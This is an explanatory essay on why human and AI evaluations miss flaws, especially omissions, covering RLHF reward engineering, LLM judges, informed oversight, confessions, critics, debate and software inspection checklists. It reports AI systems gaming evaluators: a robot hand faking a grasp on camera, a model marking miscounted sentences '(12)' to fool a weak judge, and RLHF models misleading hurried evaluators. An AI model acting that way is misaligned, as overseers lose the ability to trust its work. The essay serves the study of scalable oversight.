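# Designing human evaluations that cover every relevant consideration

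## What an expensive evaluation is and how it can miss things

An expensive evaluation is a slow, careful human judgment of one output of an AI system. For example, a doctor checks a drafted clinical note against the recording of the visit, or a programmer reviews a proposed code change line by line. Developers train systems on these judgments and also use them as the standard for deciding whether to trust a faster, automatic score. Both uses assume that the evaluator noticed what mattered, including anything the output should have contained but didn't. Researchers who have tested this assumption mostly find that it fails, often by a wide margin.

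### From a human judgment to a training signal

The best-known way to train on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps. First, the developer samples outputs from a model and asks people to judge them, often by choosing the better of two answers to the same request. Second, the developer fits another model, the reward model, to those judgments. The reward model assigns a score to any output and is trained to score the answers people preferred higher than the ones they rejected. Third, the original model produces many new outputs, few of which people see. The reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the original model toward outputs that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far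 from where it started.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they can take a certain painkiller with their blood-pressure tablets. The chatbot writes a fluent 300-word answer saying that they can, listing the usual doses, and advising them to take both with food. The answer makes one false statement, that the painkiller has no effect on blood pressure, and omits one warning, that people with weak kidneys should ask a doctor before combining the two.

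An evaluator might compare this answer with a second one that is identical except that it includes the kidney warning. An evaluator who doesn't notice the difference picks by feel, and may well pick the shorter answer. If enough evaluators do the same, the reward model learns to give the warning no value or a slightly negative one, and the chatbot learns to leave it out. Because the reward model can only imitate the evaluations it gets, their quality is one part of what researchers call the reward engineering problem.

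Casper and colleagues recount a physical version of the same failure, described by Krakovna and colleagues (2020). A robotic hand was supposed to learn to grasp an object, and people judged its attempts from two-dimensional images. The hand instead learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle, and the people approved.

### Why careful judgments are few

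Careful reading takes expert time. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* covers a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. The physicians evaluated 356 (4.7%) of the 7,545 notes the scribe helped to create. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that clinicians took a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note in simulation. At that pace, editing all 7,545 notes would take about 566 hours, or 18 hours per physician. Rating the severity of every error in them would probably take longer.

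A fixed budget buys either many shallow judgments or a few deep ones. Casper and colleagues list this trade-off as one of the fundamental limits of RLHF, and add that evaluators who are paid per example have a reason to work less carefully.

Developers use a proxy, meaning a fast automatic score, for the outputs that nobody has time to read. One such proxy is the reward model. Another is the LLM judge, a language model that scores outputs in place of a human evaluator. To test a proxy, a developer compares its scores with the expensive evaluations on the small set of outputs that have both. If the doctors overlooked missing warnings and the judge overlooks them too, the two sets of scores will still agree closely.

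LLM judges do seem to miss omissions more often than other errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions of an LLM judge, all with no reasoning budget, on pairs of clinical notes that differed by a single error. When the error was an added or altered statement, the judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When the error was a missing fact, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, where 50% is chance. A judge from a second model family did better in absolute terms, but the gap between the two kinds of error remained. In published audits that the paper cites, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in AI-drafted notes, so the judges are weakest on what may be the most common kind of error. This weakness could be found only by checking the judges against a standard that registers omissions.

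### A false statement, an omission and an unasked question

An evaluator can read the false claim that the painkiller has no effect on blood pressure and miss the error. But the claim is at least on the page, and the evaluator could check it in a drug handbook in a minute.

With the missing kidney warning, there is no such sentence. The evaluator may know that kidneys matter here, but nothing in the text brings them to mind. This is an omission, something a good answer needed and this one lacks. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why omissions are hard to catch. A reviewer can challenge a listed item because it is there, but to find a missing item, the reviewer has to come up with it, which is the same work as writing the list. When the researchers planted errors in answer keys and had language models review them, the models caught surplus items six to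 seven times as often as missing ones.

It is less clear that people share this lopsidedness. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician fixed all four. Fox and colleagues, who also discuss this experiment, report that the physicians caught omissions and objective errors at about the same rate, a quarter to a third of each. Four faulty drafts are too few to conclude that people find omissions as easily as errors, but the results suggest that human evaluators miss many of both.

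A 300-word answer leaves out nearly everything known about both medicines, so somebody has to decide which absences count as omissions. This is hard to judge. When Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade the importance of the same clinical details, the grades agreed barely better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric the figure was 0.66, although a different pair of models graded a larger set of items. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), a study of AI answers to questions about scholarly papers, all ten experts brought up some kind of incompleteness without prompting. The schema separates major omissions, such as an ignored section, from subtle ones, which can do just as much harm because the answer looks informative enough, as with the missing kidney warning.

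An evaluator can also fail to think of a consideration at all. Suppose the doses in the answer are right for someone who takes the painkiller once for a headache but too high for someone who takes it daily for months. An evaluator who never wonders how long the person plans to take it can check every sentence against the handbook, spot the false one, notice that the kidney warning is missing, and still miss the problem with the doses. Extra time does little to help, because the evaluator has no reason to think anything is left to look for, so the question has to come from another source.

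### Counting what an evaluator finds

Suppose a longer output has 10 real flaws and an evaluator reports 8 problems, of which 6 are real flaws and 2 are false alarms (complaints about things that are fine). The detection rate, which is the share of real flaws found, is 6 out of 10, or 60%. The evaluator missed the other 4 flaws, and 2 of the 8 reports, or 25%, are wrong.

Neither number means much alone. An evaluator who objects to every sentence will find every false one, at the price of a useless report. One of the automatic methods that Fox and colleagues tested checks a note for every fact in the transcript of the consultation. Under the rule "flag the note if anything is absent", it flagged 98.7% of the notes that had no planted error. (This is a false-alarm rate per sound note, a different denominator from the 2 in 8 above. Studies use both, and one cannot compare them directly.)

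Changing an evaluator's instructions can make it look more thorough without making it better at telling flawed work from sound work. Fox and colleagues ran two versions of a judge prompt on clinical texts that physicians had labelled. The versions differed only in a clause that asked the judge to check for completeness as well. With the clause, the judge flagged 96.8% of the flawed texts, up from 87.8%, but it also flagged 72.9% of the sound ones, up from 52.8%. It did not get better at ranking flawed texts below sound ones. The errors in these texts were all wrong statements, not omissions, so the experiment cannot show whether the clause helps a judge find omissions. It does show why evaluations that report a higher detection rate should also report the false alarm rate.

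In ordinary work, nobody knows that there are 10 flaws. The evaluator hands in 8 reports, and nothing in them shows that the evaluator missed 4 flaws, although statisticians can estimate how many remain. To measure a detection rate, researchers need an independent source for the total number of flaws.

### How researchers establish what evaluators missed

One option is to seed errors, which means researchers take a sound output, damage it in known places, and count how many of them each evaluator reports. In the medicine example, they would start from a correct answer, insert the false sentence and delete the kidney warning. Researchers studying peer review have long used this method. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on peer review and predatory publishers, recounts an experiment in which researchers put nine major and five minor errors into papers that a journal had already accepted.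 They sent three of these papers to more than 600 reviewers of the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each one. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 to 3 of the nine major errors, roughly 30%. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites an experiment of the same design in which reviewers also found an average of three errors, and nearly a quarter found one or none.

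The count is exact, but it covers only the flaws that the researchers thought of. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes manuscripts with ten deliberate errors each, which the researchers created by breaking reporting guidelines such as CONSORT, the standard list of what a report of a randomised trial should contain. A reviewer who uses the CONSORT checklist on such a manuscript has something close to the answer key. The detection rate would then overstate how well the checklist works, and it would not measure whether reviewers notice considerations that are on nobody's list. A smaller problem is that the original text may have flaws of its own, and an evaluator who reports one of those may be marked as raising a false alarm.

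Omissions are especially hard to seed because real documents often repeat facts. Fox and colleagues found that 32% of the facts in their clinical notes appeared in more than one place. They tried 126 times to remove a fact, and 55 attempts (44%) failed their checks, mostly because the fact survived elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. Results on seeded notes also did not carry over to real ones. One of their detectors flagged 2.7% of sound notes in the seeded set, but 22.4% of real notes in which a panel had verified no error. Some of those extra flags may well be correct, since real notes are less complete than seeded ones and the panel could have missed things. Seeding avoids this uncertainty, but it returns when the errors are natural.

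Researchers who want natural flaws can instead have a second, more careful expert check the same output and list what the first evaluator missed. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a finding on natural flaws, that peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. That is worse than the 30% for seeded errors, but the two figures come from different papers and concern different kinds of flaw, so I would not read a trend into them.

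A later review is also limited, because the second expert has their own blind spots and standard of strictness. Fox and colleagues cite one study in which ten clinicians showed only fair agreement on whether an automatic judge's flags were genuine. In another study they cite, clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a set of AI-written notes, while a calibrated automatic reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. An evaluation's measured detection rate could easily be 60% against a lenient second reader and 20% against a strict one.

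The remaining option is a reference list of what a good answer should contain, written before anyone judges the answer. For the medicine question, a pharmacist might list the kidney warning, the effect on blood pressure and the maximum dose. Researchers would then count how many of the items missing from the answer each evaluator reported. This works only if the list itself is complete. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written reference notes from two public collections against transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy. The averages were 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other, and missing facts were the largest group. AI models did the auditing, so the exact counts deserve some caution.

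Developers increasingly have language models write the lists, and Chen and colleagues found that these lists also leave things out. In a deployment with 43,227 scored items, omissions outnumbered other errors in model-written answer keys by ten to one. In controlled tests, the models were much better at judging whether a given item belonged on a list than at producing the list. Giving the models time to reason closed that gap when a short rule defined the right answers, but no such rule can generate all the warnings a patient needs.

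### Agreement is not coverage

Because it is so hard to count all the flaws in an output, developers often measure agreement instead. They give the same output to two evaluators and check whether the verdicts match. Suppose both evaluators of the medicine answer catch the false statement but overlook the missing kidney warning. They agree perfectly but have found only half of the flaws. If one had caught only the false statement and the other only the missing warning, together they would have found both flaws without agreeing on either.

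How much a second evaluator helps depends on whether both evaluators miss the same things. Suppose two people each find 60% of 10 flaws. If their misses are independent, both overlook a given flaw with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so together they miss 1.6 flaws on average. If they have the same blind spots, they miss 4, and paying for the second evaluator gains nothing. The physicians in the patient-message experiment were closer to having the same blind spots. According to the PcMED Project, at least 13 of the 20 missed each of the four faulty drafts, so a majority vote would have passed all four.

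Casper and colleagues give some reasons why evaluators make the same mistakes, including common misconceptions and instructions that push everyone toward the same kind of answer. They also note that OpenAI has described choosing evaluators whose judgments agreed with those of its researchers. This removes careless people, but it may also select people who overlook whatever the researchers overlook.

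### Four aids to thoroughness

Developers have tried four kinds of help for evaluators. Checklists and rubrics supply the considerations in advance. A checklist lists things to look for, such as "kidney disease", and a rubric gives criteria with points that turn the findings into a score. Claim decomposition splits the answer into short statements, so the evaluator has to check the sentence about blood pressure by itself instead of skimming past it in a fluent paragraph. References and search let the evaluator compare the answer with outside sources, such as the handbook's entry on the two medicines. Critiques written by AI identify specific suspected flaws, such as the answer never mentioning kidneys, and the evaluator decides whether each one is real.

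## Theoretical arguments about what evaluators overlook

AI safety researchers argued for AI-written critiques before they had models that could write good ones. They started from the premise that an evaluator who is smarter than the system and has unlimited time can still miss what is wrong with the system's work.

### The reward engineering problem

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the reward engineering problem, a name he took from Daniel Dewey. An agent A acts in an environment and leaves a transcript of what it did. An evaluator H assesses the transcript, A receives a reward between 0 and 1, and training pushes A toward whatever earns more. Christiano assumed that H is smarter than A and makes good decisions, and that developers can consult H as often as they like. The problem is how to run the evaluation so that A earns the most reward by making good decisions.

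These are generous assumptions. H is never tired, rushed or out of its depth, so any failure that remains has some other cause.

In Christiano's example, someone asks A to draw a picture, and A copies an existing one with a few changes, which is a bad result if originality matters. A needed only one picture to do this, but the evaluator, H, has to consider every picture A could have copied to be sure that the drawing is original. Knowing far more about art than A wouldn't help H much, because H is missing a single fact about where the drawing came from.

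The general condition is that H must be better informed than A about what is good. If that holds, A cannot predict any gap between H's rating and the real quality of the work, so A can only aim at a high rating by aiming at good work. If A has information that H lacks, A may be able to predict such a gap, and training will reward A for using it. Even an H who is smarter than A can fail to meet the condition, because the computation that produced an action is evidence about the action, and H may lack that evidence while A has it. Suppose the chatbot in the medicine example took its maximum dose from a handbook page on a different painkiller with a similar name. An evaluator with the same handbook may not know that the sentence about the dose needs checking.

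Other ways of training A have the same problem. A developer could train A to imitate H, using a second model to distinguish A's pictures from H's, but that model would also have to recognise a copy. The developer could instead infer H's values from H's behaviour and score A's pictures accordingly, but the inferred scoring rule would then replace H as the evaluator, and applying it would require the same missing fact. H can't solve the problem by rejecting whatever it doesn't fully understand, because every real action has consequences that nobody has thought through, so H would have to reject everything.

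Heavy punishment might make up for rare detection, but someone has to look for the offence at least occasionally. If H catches one copy in 100, a penalty of a little more than 100 times what A gains by copying means that A loses on average when it copies. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* applies penalties to an agent that writes a critical analysis from material in a library. The overseer specifies a set of forbidden actions, and the rewards make the agent prefer a safe action to any known forbidden one. If no evaluator ever considers how long the patient will take the painkiller, they have no chance of catching a dose that is wrong for long-term use, and no penalty is large enough to deter the agent from recommending it.

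### Asking the agent to expose its own flaws

The obvious remedy is to show H how A arrived at its action. This is easy if A has a component that selects which paintings to look at, because the developer can tell H which painting A looked at. But if A memorised the painting during training, the painting exists only as a pattern in A's parameters, and the developer has no such step to report. *Informed oversight*, a short formal treatment of the problem, likewise concludes that an evaluator who sees A's thought process can use all of A's information only by understanding something about how A thinks.

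For these harder cases, Christiano proposed that A produce, along with the picture, whatever information best helps H evaluate it. For example, A might point out the training images that its drawing most resembles. Christiano saw two problems with this. Good explanations are hard to learn because the range of possible explanations is huge. A also has a conflict of interest, because it is rewarded both for work that H rates highly and for information that helps H, and sometimes the most helpful information lowers the rating.

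A bonus for disclosure doesn't fix this. Suppose a complete answer to the medicine question earns 0.8, and an answer without the kidney warning earns 0.8 if H overlooks the gap but 0.5 if A points it out. With a bonus of 0.2 for a useful disclosure, A gets 0.7 for disclosing the gap and 0.8 for staying silent, so training favours silence. With a bonus of 0.4, disclosing the gap earns 0.9. But a complete answer has nothing to disclose and still earns 0.8, so A does best by leaving the warning out on purpose and then disclosing the gap. Any bonus above 0.3, the amount needed to make disclosure score higher than silence, also makes a flawed answer with a disclosure score higher than a complete answer.

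In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders accepts the side effect and tries to make it temporary. H remembers every explanation it has received, and A earns the explanation reward only for information that is new to H. The first time A submits a bad action that looks good, along with an account of what is wrong with it, A is rewarded for both. The second time, H recognises the trick and scores both low. Saunders notes that A gets little practice at each kind of explanation because it is rewarded only once, that there may be a period when A can perform a trick but cannot yet explain it, and that the method fails for flaws whose explanation doesn't carry over to other cases. Explanations of omissions probably carry over only partly. After one disclosure, H will look for missing kidney warnings, which is roughly how a checklist grows, but it will have learned little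 about what the next answer will leave out.

A more recent approach removes the penalty for disclosure. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training at OpenAI in which a model first answers and then writes a "confession", a second output rewarded only for honesty. The confession does not affect the reward for the answer. A model could still try to deceive the judge of the confession, but the researchers expect honesty to be easier. If a false confession fools the judge half the time and an honest one convinces the judge more often, honesty earns more reward.

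They tested this with a deliberately weak judge and requests that specified how many words each sentence should have. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, and the judge got worse at spotting violations in the answers as training went on. The same weak judge evaluated the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Apparently, a judge that cannot count reliably can still confirm a miscount when it is pointed out.

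In that experiment, though, the user had stated the requirement, whereas nobody asked the chatbot for a kidney warning. Barak and colleagues found that models failed to confess more often when they were confused than when they had broken a rule intentionally. A chatbot that never connected the painkiller with kidneys could not confess to leaving out the warning. They also warn that a model may answer honestly only the questions that people know to ask.

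It is also uncertain how strongly ordinary training teaches models to hide flaws. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reported that training on human feedback made models better at convincing hurried evaluators of wrong answers without making the answers more accurate. In a later ICLR Blogposts article, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and found serious problems. In the reading-comprehension task, the reward model never saw the story the questions were about. The model being trained saw so little of the story that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, which left it little to learn except persuasion. When the three repaired one version of this task and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluation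 or rerun the programming task, and the original researchers told them that the limited information was part of the design. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll still consider the general risk real.

### A critic with a reward of its own

Another way to resolve the conflict is to have a different model expose flaws. A critic reads the medicine answer and earns reward for each flaw that H accepts as valid. The critic loses no reward by pointing out the missing kidney warning. Since the evaluator will probably hear about the omission, the chatbot does best to include the warning.

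*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes a general scheme for this kind of help, called recursive reward modeling. A user first trains a simple agent, A₁, by judging its outputs directly. A₁ then helps the user judge a more capable agent, A₂, which later helps with A₃, and so on. The paper's example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Scoring whole novels by reading them would take too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and track how the characters develop. Each of these tasks is simpler than writing a novel, and the user can train the assistants by the same method.

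The scheme assumes that for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues note that yes-or-no questions are an exception. An evaluator who sees only "yes" has to work out the answer independently, though asking for an explanation usually makes evaluation the easier task again.

They also saw that splitting up the evaluation can introduce new omissions. The division "needs to be exhaustive", because the agent may push any aspect that nobody assesses in an arbitrary direction. If no assistant checks whether the novel's ending follows from its plot, training gives the agent no incentive to write an ending that makes sense. They suggested having one agent propose a division and another criticise it by naming aspects it leaves out. They left open whether small mistakes by early assistants would grow into larger ones further up the chain.

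A separate critic did not draw the picture, so unlike the confessing model, it must search for the source much as H would. Leike and colleagues mention that the agents might share parameters or be copies of one another, and a copy of A would at least have memorised the same painting. But it would also tend to share A's gaps in knowledge. For example, if the chatbot lacks the fact about kidneys, a critic made from it will lack that fact too.

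The critic's reward is also a problem. H decides which flaws are valid, so the critic is rewarded for every complaint that H accepts, including plausible false ones. Experiments are needed to show how often this happens and whether models report the flaws they can detect. In theory, the remedy is to let someone respond to the critic.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned that reply into a zero-sum game. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim, which the researchers call empirical, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

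"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates its game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice then says Bali is out because the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. After Bob's first answer, the judge might have forgotten about passports and thought the matter settled. Alice raises the passport problem because she would otherwise lose.

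The debate follows only one line of argument and leaves out the beaches, the temperatures and the case for Hawaii. If both agents play as well as possible, each picks the point most likely to decide the matter, so a single debate is evidence about all the arguments they could have had. One successful objection is enough to win, unlike in competitive debating, where a team loses credit for each opposing argument it leaves unanswered.

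The judge can reach the right verdict without getting a full list of what was wrong with an answer, which is a problem for a developer who wants complete evaluations. Bob can beat the medicine answer by quoting the false sentence about blood pressure and never mention the missing kidney warning. Over many rounds of training, that warning should come up too, since any remaining flaw gives an opponent a way to win. But the transcript of one debate is a poor basis for a score that depends on how many flaws an answer has.

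Irving and colleagues explain the power of the game with an analogy to complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Let H(q, x) mean that the judge, after a quick check, accepts answer x to question q. A system that proposes answers for the judge to check can solve problems of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x)". With an opponent, the form becomes

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

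which reads: there is an answer x such that, for every objection y, the judge still accepts x. The judge never goes through all the objections. The opponent searches for the best one, and the judge looks only at that. With enough rounds, perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the time needed is enormous. The researchers stress that this is only an analogy.

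Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits and a small neural network as the judge. Given six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest and a lying agent chose the six pixels between them, and the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, the honest agent won 88.9% of the time. The lies that succeeded were concentrated on 8s and 9s; it was especially easy, for instance, to pass off a 5 as an 8. These lies probably succeeded because refuting them required showing that something was absent. To refute "8", the honest agent needed to show empty background where an 8 has a stroke, but the agents could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit.

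We can learn little about human judges from a neural network that reads digits. Later experiments tested human judges by showing them two opposed AI arguments. Irving and colleagues worry mainly that people may keep believing what they already believed, fail to understand the debate, or misjudge a case built from many weak pieces of evidence, where refuting one piece shouldn't decide the result. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) pairs debate with transparency tools, methods for inspecting a model's internal workings, which is a return to Christiano's first remedy.

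### Showing one omission and showing there are none

Critics and debates both rely on flaws being easier to check than to find. This is mostly true of specific flaws. If a critic writes that the medicine answer never mentions kidneys, the evaluator can search the answer for the word and look up the two medicines in a handbook. A programmer told that a function crashes on an empty list can run it on one. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with language models.

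Evaluators can struggle to decide whether an omission matters, and in specialist work they may not understand the flaw itself. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in which one agent claims that Lemma 23.8 contains the first mistake. A judge who doesn't know the mathematics can't assess this claim until the agents have narrowed their disagreement to a single step that the judge can follow.

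A single missing item can refute the claim that an answer leaves nothing out, but confirming the claim requires considering everything the answer doesn't mention. Leike and colleagues show that checking can be easier than solving with a standard puzzle, in which the task is to find a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Anyone can check a proposed trip by tracing it. The claim that no such trip exists is harder to check, because there is nothing to trace and no one knows a general way to write a short proof.

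Judges can sometimes check a claim of completeness quickly. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about how many prime numbers there are below some limit. Suppose the limit is 1,024. The correct count is 172, but Alice misses one prime and claims 171. Bob asks for her count below 512. Because her total is one short, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. They keep halving the range this way until, after ten halvings, they reach a single number. The judge tests that number and finds a missing prime without having to list the primes.

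This works because the numbers come in a known order and every missing prime has to be in one half or the other. The considerations for a painkiller have no such order. A pharmacist can divide them into dose, interactions and existing illnesses, and an answer can pass on all three but still be wrong for someone who takes the medicine daily for months, because duration was not on the list. A second agent can point out that duration is missing. If it finds nothing missing, someone still has to decide whether the list is complete.

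A critic's report that nothing is missing from an answer is stronger evidence when the critic is more thorough. Suppose that 40 of 100 answers lack a warning they need, and that a critic finds 60% of these gaps and never raises a false alarm. It flags 24 answers and passes 76, of which 16 are flawed, so the risk that a passed answer is flawed is 21%, down from 40% before the check. A critic that finds only 10% of the gaps passes 96 answers, of which 36 are flawed, so the risk is still about 38%. Both critics report finding nothing missing in the answers they pass, so an evaluator who doesn't know their detection rates cannot tell which risk applies.

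## Experiments with checklists and review instructions in software

Researchers were counting the defects programmers found in each other's work long before anyone trained a language model on human judgments. Fagan described formal software inspection in 1976, and its advocates have claimed that it catches 50% to 90% of the defects in a document, but in many experiments reviewers find fewer. Some of these experiments also vary the instructions reviewers get, so they can show how much it helps to tell people what to look for or how to look.

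### Three ways to read a document

In unguided reading, which software researchers call ad hoc reading, reviewers get the document and are asked to report any defects. How they search depends on their own habits and experience.

Checklist reading gives reviewers a list of questions. In *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999) gave developers one page of 27 questions about programs written in the language C. One question was "Are the indices of arrays within the specific boundaries?" An array is a numbered list of values, and a program that tries to read the eleventh value in a list of ten has a defect.

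Perspective-based reading gives each reviewer a role, such as tester, designer or user, and a scenario, which is a set of steps to follow in that role. In the tester's scenario from *Using Inspection Technology in Object-oriented Development Projects* (Laitenberger, Atkison and El Emam, 2000), the reviewer lists the inputs and outputs of each operation, sorts the possible inputs into classes whose members the program should treat alike, and writes the smallest set of test cases that covers every class. The reviewer also answers a few questions along the way, such as whether the operation can handle every class of input.

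A checklist for the medicine answer might include the item "Does the answer mention kidney disease?" A tester's scenario might instead include instructions to write down several different people who could have asked the question and work out what would happen to each of them if they followed the answer.

The researchers who studied the C programs saw four weaknesses in checklists. Organisations compile them from past defects, so reviewers may overlook kinds of defect that nobody has recorded. Checklists tend to have too many questions and rarely explain how to answer them. Reviewers don't have to write down how they reached an answer, so nobody can repeat the check. And every reviewer has to examine everything, which can overwhelm them with detail. Scenarios are meant to fix this by making reviewers produce something, such as a set of test cases, and by giving each reviewer a smaller share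 of the document.

### Roles against checklists

An early version of the idea gave each reviewer a scenario, which set out a class of defects to look for, rather than a role. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) tried it on requirements documents, which describe what a program should do. According to a summary by Laitenberger and colleagues, students with scenarios found more defects than students who read unguided or with a checklist, and an experiment with professionals had a similar result. Two other student experiments did not confirm this result, perhaps because the participants had too many new things to learn at once. A meta-analysis of five experiments favoured the scenarios, but the size of the benefit was very uncertain.

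The experiment with the C checklist involved 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom, a German maker of telecommunications equipment, in three runs of 20. They worked in pairs. In the perspective-based condition, one member of each pair read as a code analyst, working out from the code what each function does and comparing that with the specification. The other read as a tester, inventing test cases and running through them mentally. Pairs found more distinct defects with the two roles than with the checklist, and spent less time per defect. Because the experiment was also a training course, every developer learned and used both methods, and there was no unguided group. The result favours roles over a checklist but can't show whether the checklist was better than reading without guidance.

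The same research group found a large difference for design documents. In this experiment, 18 practitioners worked in teams of three to inspect diagrams of a planned program. Laitenberger and colleagues report that teams found 58% of the defects when the three members took the roles of designer, tester and implementer (the person who has to write the code), and 43% when they used a checklist. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.025). Counting all the time spent, inspections took 56 minutes per defect with roles and 132 minutes with a checklist. Each team used both methods, so differences in ability between teams don't bias the comparison, but there were only six teams.

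In *An Experimental Comparison of Checklist-Based Reading and Perspective-Based Reading*, Sabaliauskaite, Matsukawa and colleagues had 59 third-year students at Osaka University inspect design diagrams in December 2001. The 21 students with a checklist found 70% of the defects on average, and the 38 with assigned roles found 69%. When the researchers simulated teams by pooling the reports of three students at a time, the checklist teams did better.

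### Why the results differ

The 70% and 69% almost certainly have different denominators, so they don't show that the two groups did equally well. The diagrams contained 15 planted defects. Students with the checklist inspected all the diagrams, whereas students with a role inspected only those relevant to that role. Students with the checklist took 63 minutes on average, at 6.2 minutes per defect, so each found about 10 defects. Students with a role took 51 minutes, at 10.2 minutes per defect, so each found about 5. Five out of 15 is 33%, so the 69% must be a share of the defects in the diagrams that each of these students inspected.

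This also explains much of the difference between teams. Only the user role covered the activity diagrams, and only the implementer role covered the component diagrams. Those two kinds of diagram contained 7 of the 15 defects, so a role team had one chance to find each of those defects, while a checklist team had three.

Suppose that each student has about a 0.7 probability of finding a defect in what they look at, and that students miss defects independently of each other. Three checklist readers would together find a given defect with probability 1 − 0.3³ = 0.97, or about 14.6 of the 15 defects. A role team with equally good members would find fewer. It would find 0.69 × 7 = 4.8 of the defects that only one member could see and at best 0.97 × 8 = 7.8 of the others, for a total of at most 12.6 defects, or 84%.

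The argument for giving reviewers different roles depends on reviewers sharing blind spots, and real reviewers do. In the design-document experiment with practitioners, three people with a checklist found only 43% of the defects between them, so either each found very little or they mostly found the same ones. Giving them different roles could have helped a lot. In the Osaka experiment, a single student with a checklist found 70% of the defects, so a team of three who all read everything would miss few.

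Other differences between the experiments could matter. The practitioners held real meetings, while the Osaka teams were only hypothetical groupings of students. The Osaka researchers wrote their own 20-question checklist with the known weaknesses of checklists in mind, so it may have been better than most. Checklist teams did better in about 98% of 56 billion possible groupings for one of the two systems and in nearly all of 10 billion for the other, but this is less conclusive than it looks because all of these groupings reuse the same 59 students.

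Other studies don't settle the question either. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues cite a comparison of 31 data sets from earlier inspections in which checklists did better than both unguided and perspective-based reading. It seems that roles can help a team when its members would otherwise miss the same things, but that they hurt when they leave part of the work to a single reader. If one evaluator checked the doses in the medicine answer and another checked the interactions, each would have half as much to read, but no one else would catch an interaction that the second evaluator missed.

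### When the guidance is too tight

Guidance that suits one piece of work can also hinder another. Seventy professional developers at an outsourcing company in India each reviewed three code changes, one small and two large. Some had no guidance and some had an 18-item checklist. The rest had a guided checklist, which took them through the same items step by step for each class and method (the units that make up a Java program) and highlighted the code to check.

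On the small change, developers with the guided checklist found more defects than those without guidance. On the harder of the two large changes, the ordinary checklist helped and the guided one made no clear difference. On the other large change, the guided checklist was associated with somewhat worse detection after adjusting for stress, review time and hours already worked that day. The guided group's whole session also took about half an hour longer. A plausible explanation is that a fixed sequence suits a short, detailed check, while in a long review, reviewers need to be free to follow a suspicion from one place to another.

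This is weak evidence, though. The guided checklist's advantage on the small change disappeared after the same statistical adjustment. The developers found an average of 12.5% of the defects in the small change, 7.5% in one large change and 2.4% in the other. That last figure is about one defect for every four reviewers, which leaves hardly anything for guidance to improve on. Most of the developers did not review code regularly, and on the large changes they answered fewer than half of the questions about what the code did. A checklist can remind reviewers to compare two parts of a program, but they won't learn much from the comparison if they don't understand either part.

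### Asking reviewers to think about security

The clearest result in this literature comes from an experiment that tested the contents of a checklist separately from the instruction to look for a certain kind of problem. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) recruited 150 people online, most of them software engineers, to review 160 lines of Java that registered users with a web service. The code contained two planted security flaws: it wrote users' private account data to a log file when a database error occurred, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break.

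The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first simply reviewed the code. The second was told that the researchers were interested in security and read a definition of a vulnerability. The other two had the same instruction plus a checklist, either a general one with 22 items or one with only the seven items relevant to this code. Both checklists included items pointing to the planted flaws.

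| What reviewers were given | Found the data leak | Found the weak algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No mention of security | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Request to focus on security | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Request and general checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Request and tailored checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

(The paper prints 61% for the last figure, but 28 out of 41 is 68%.)

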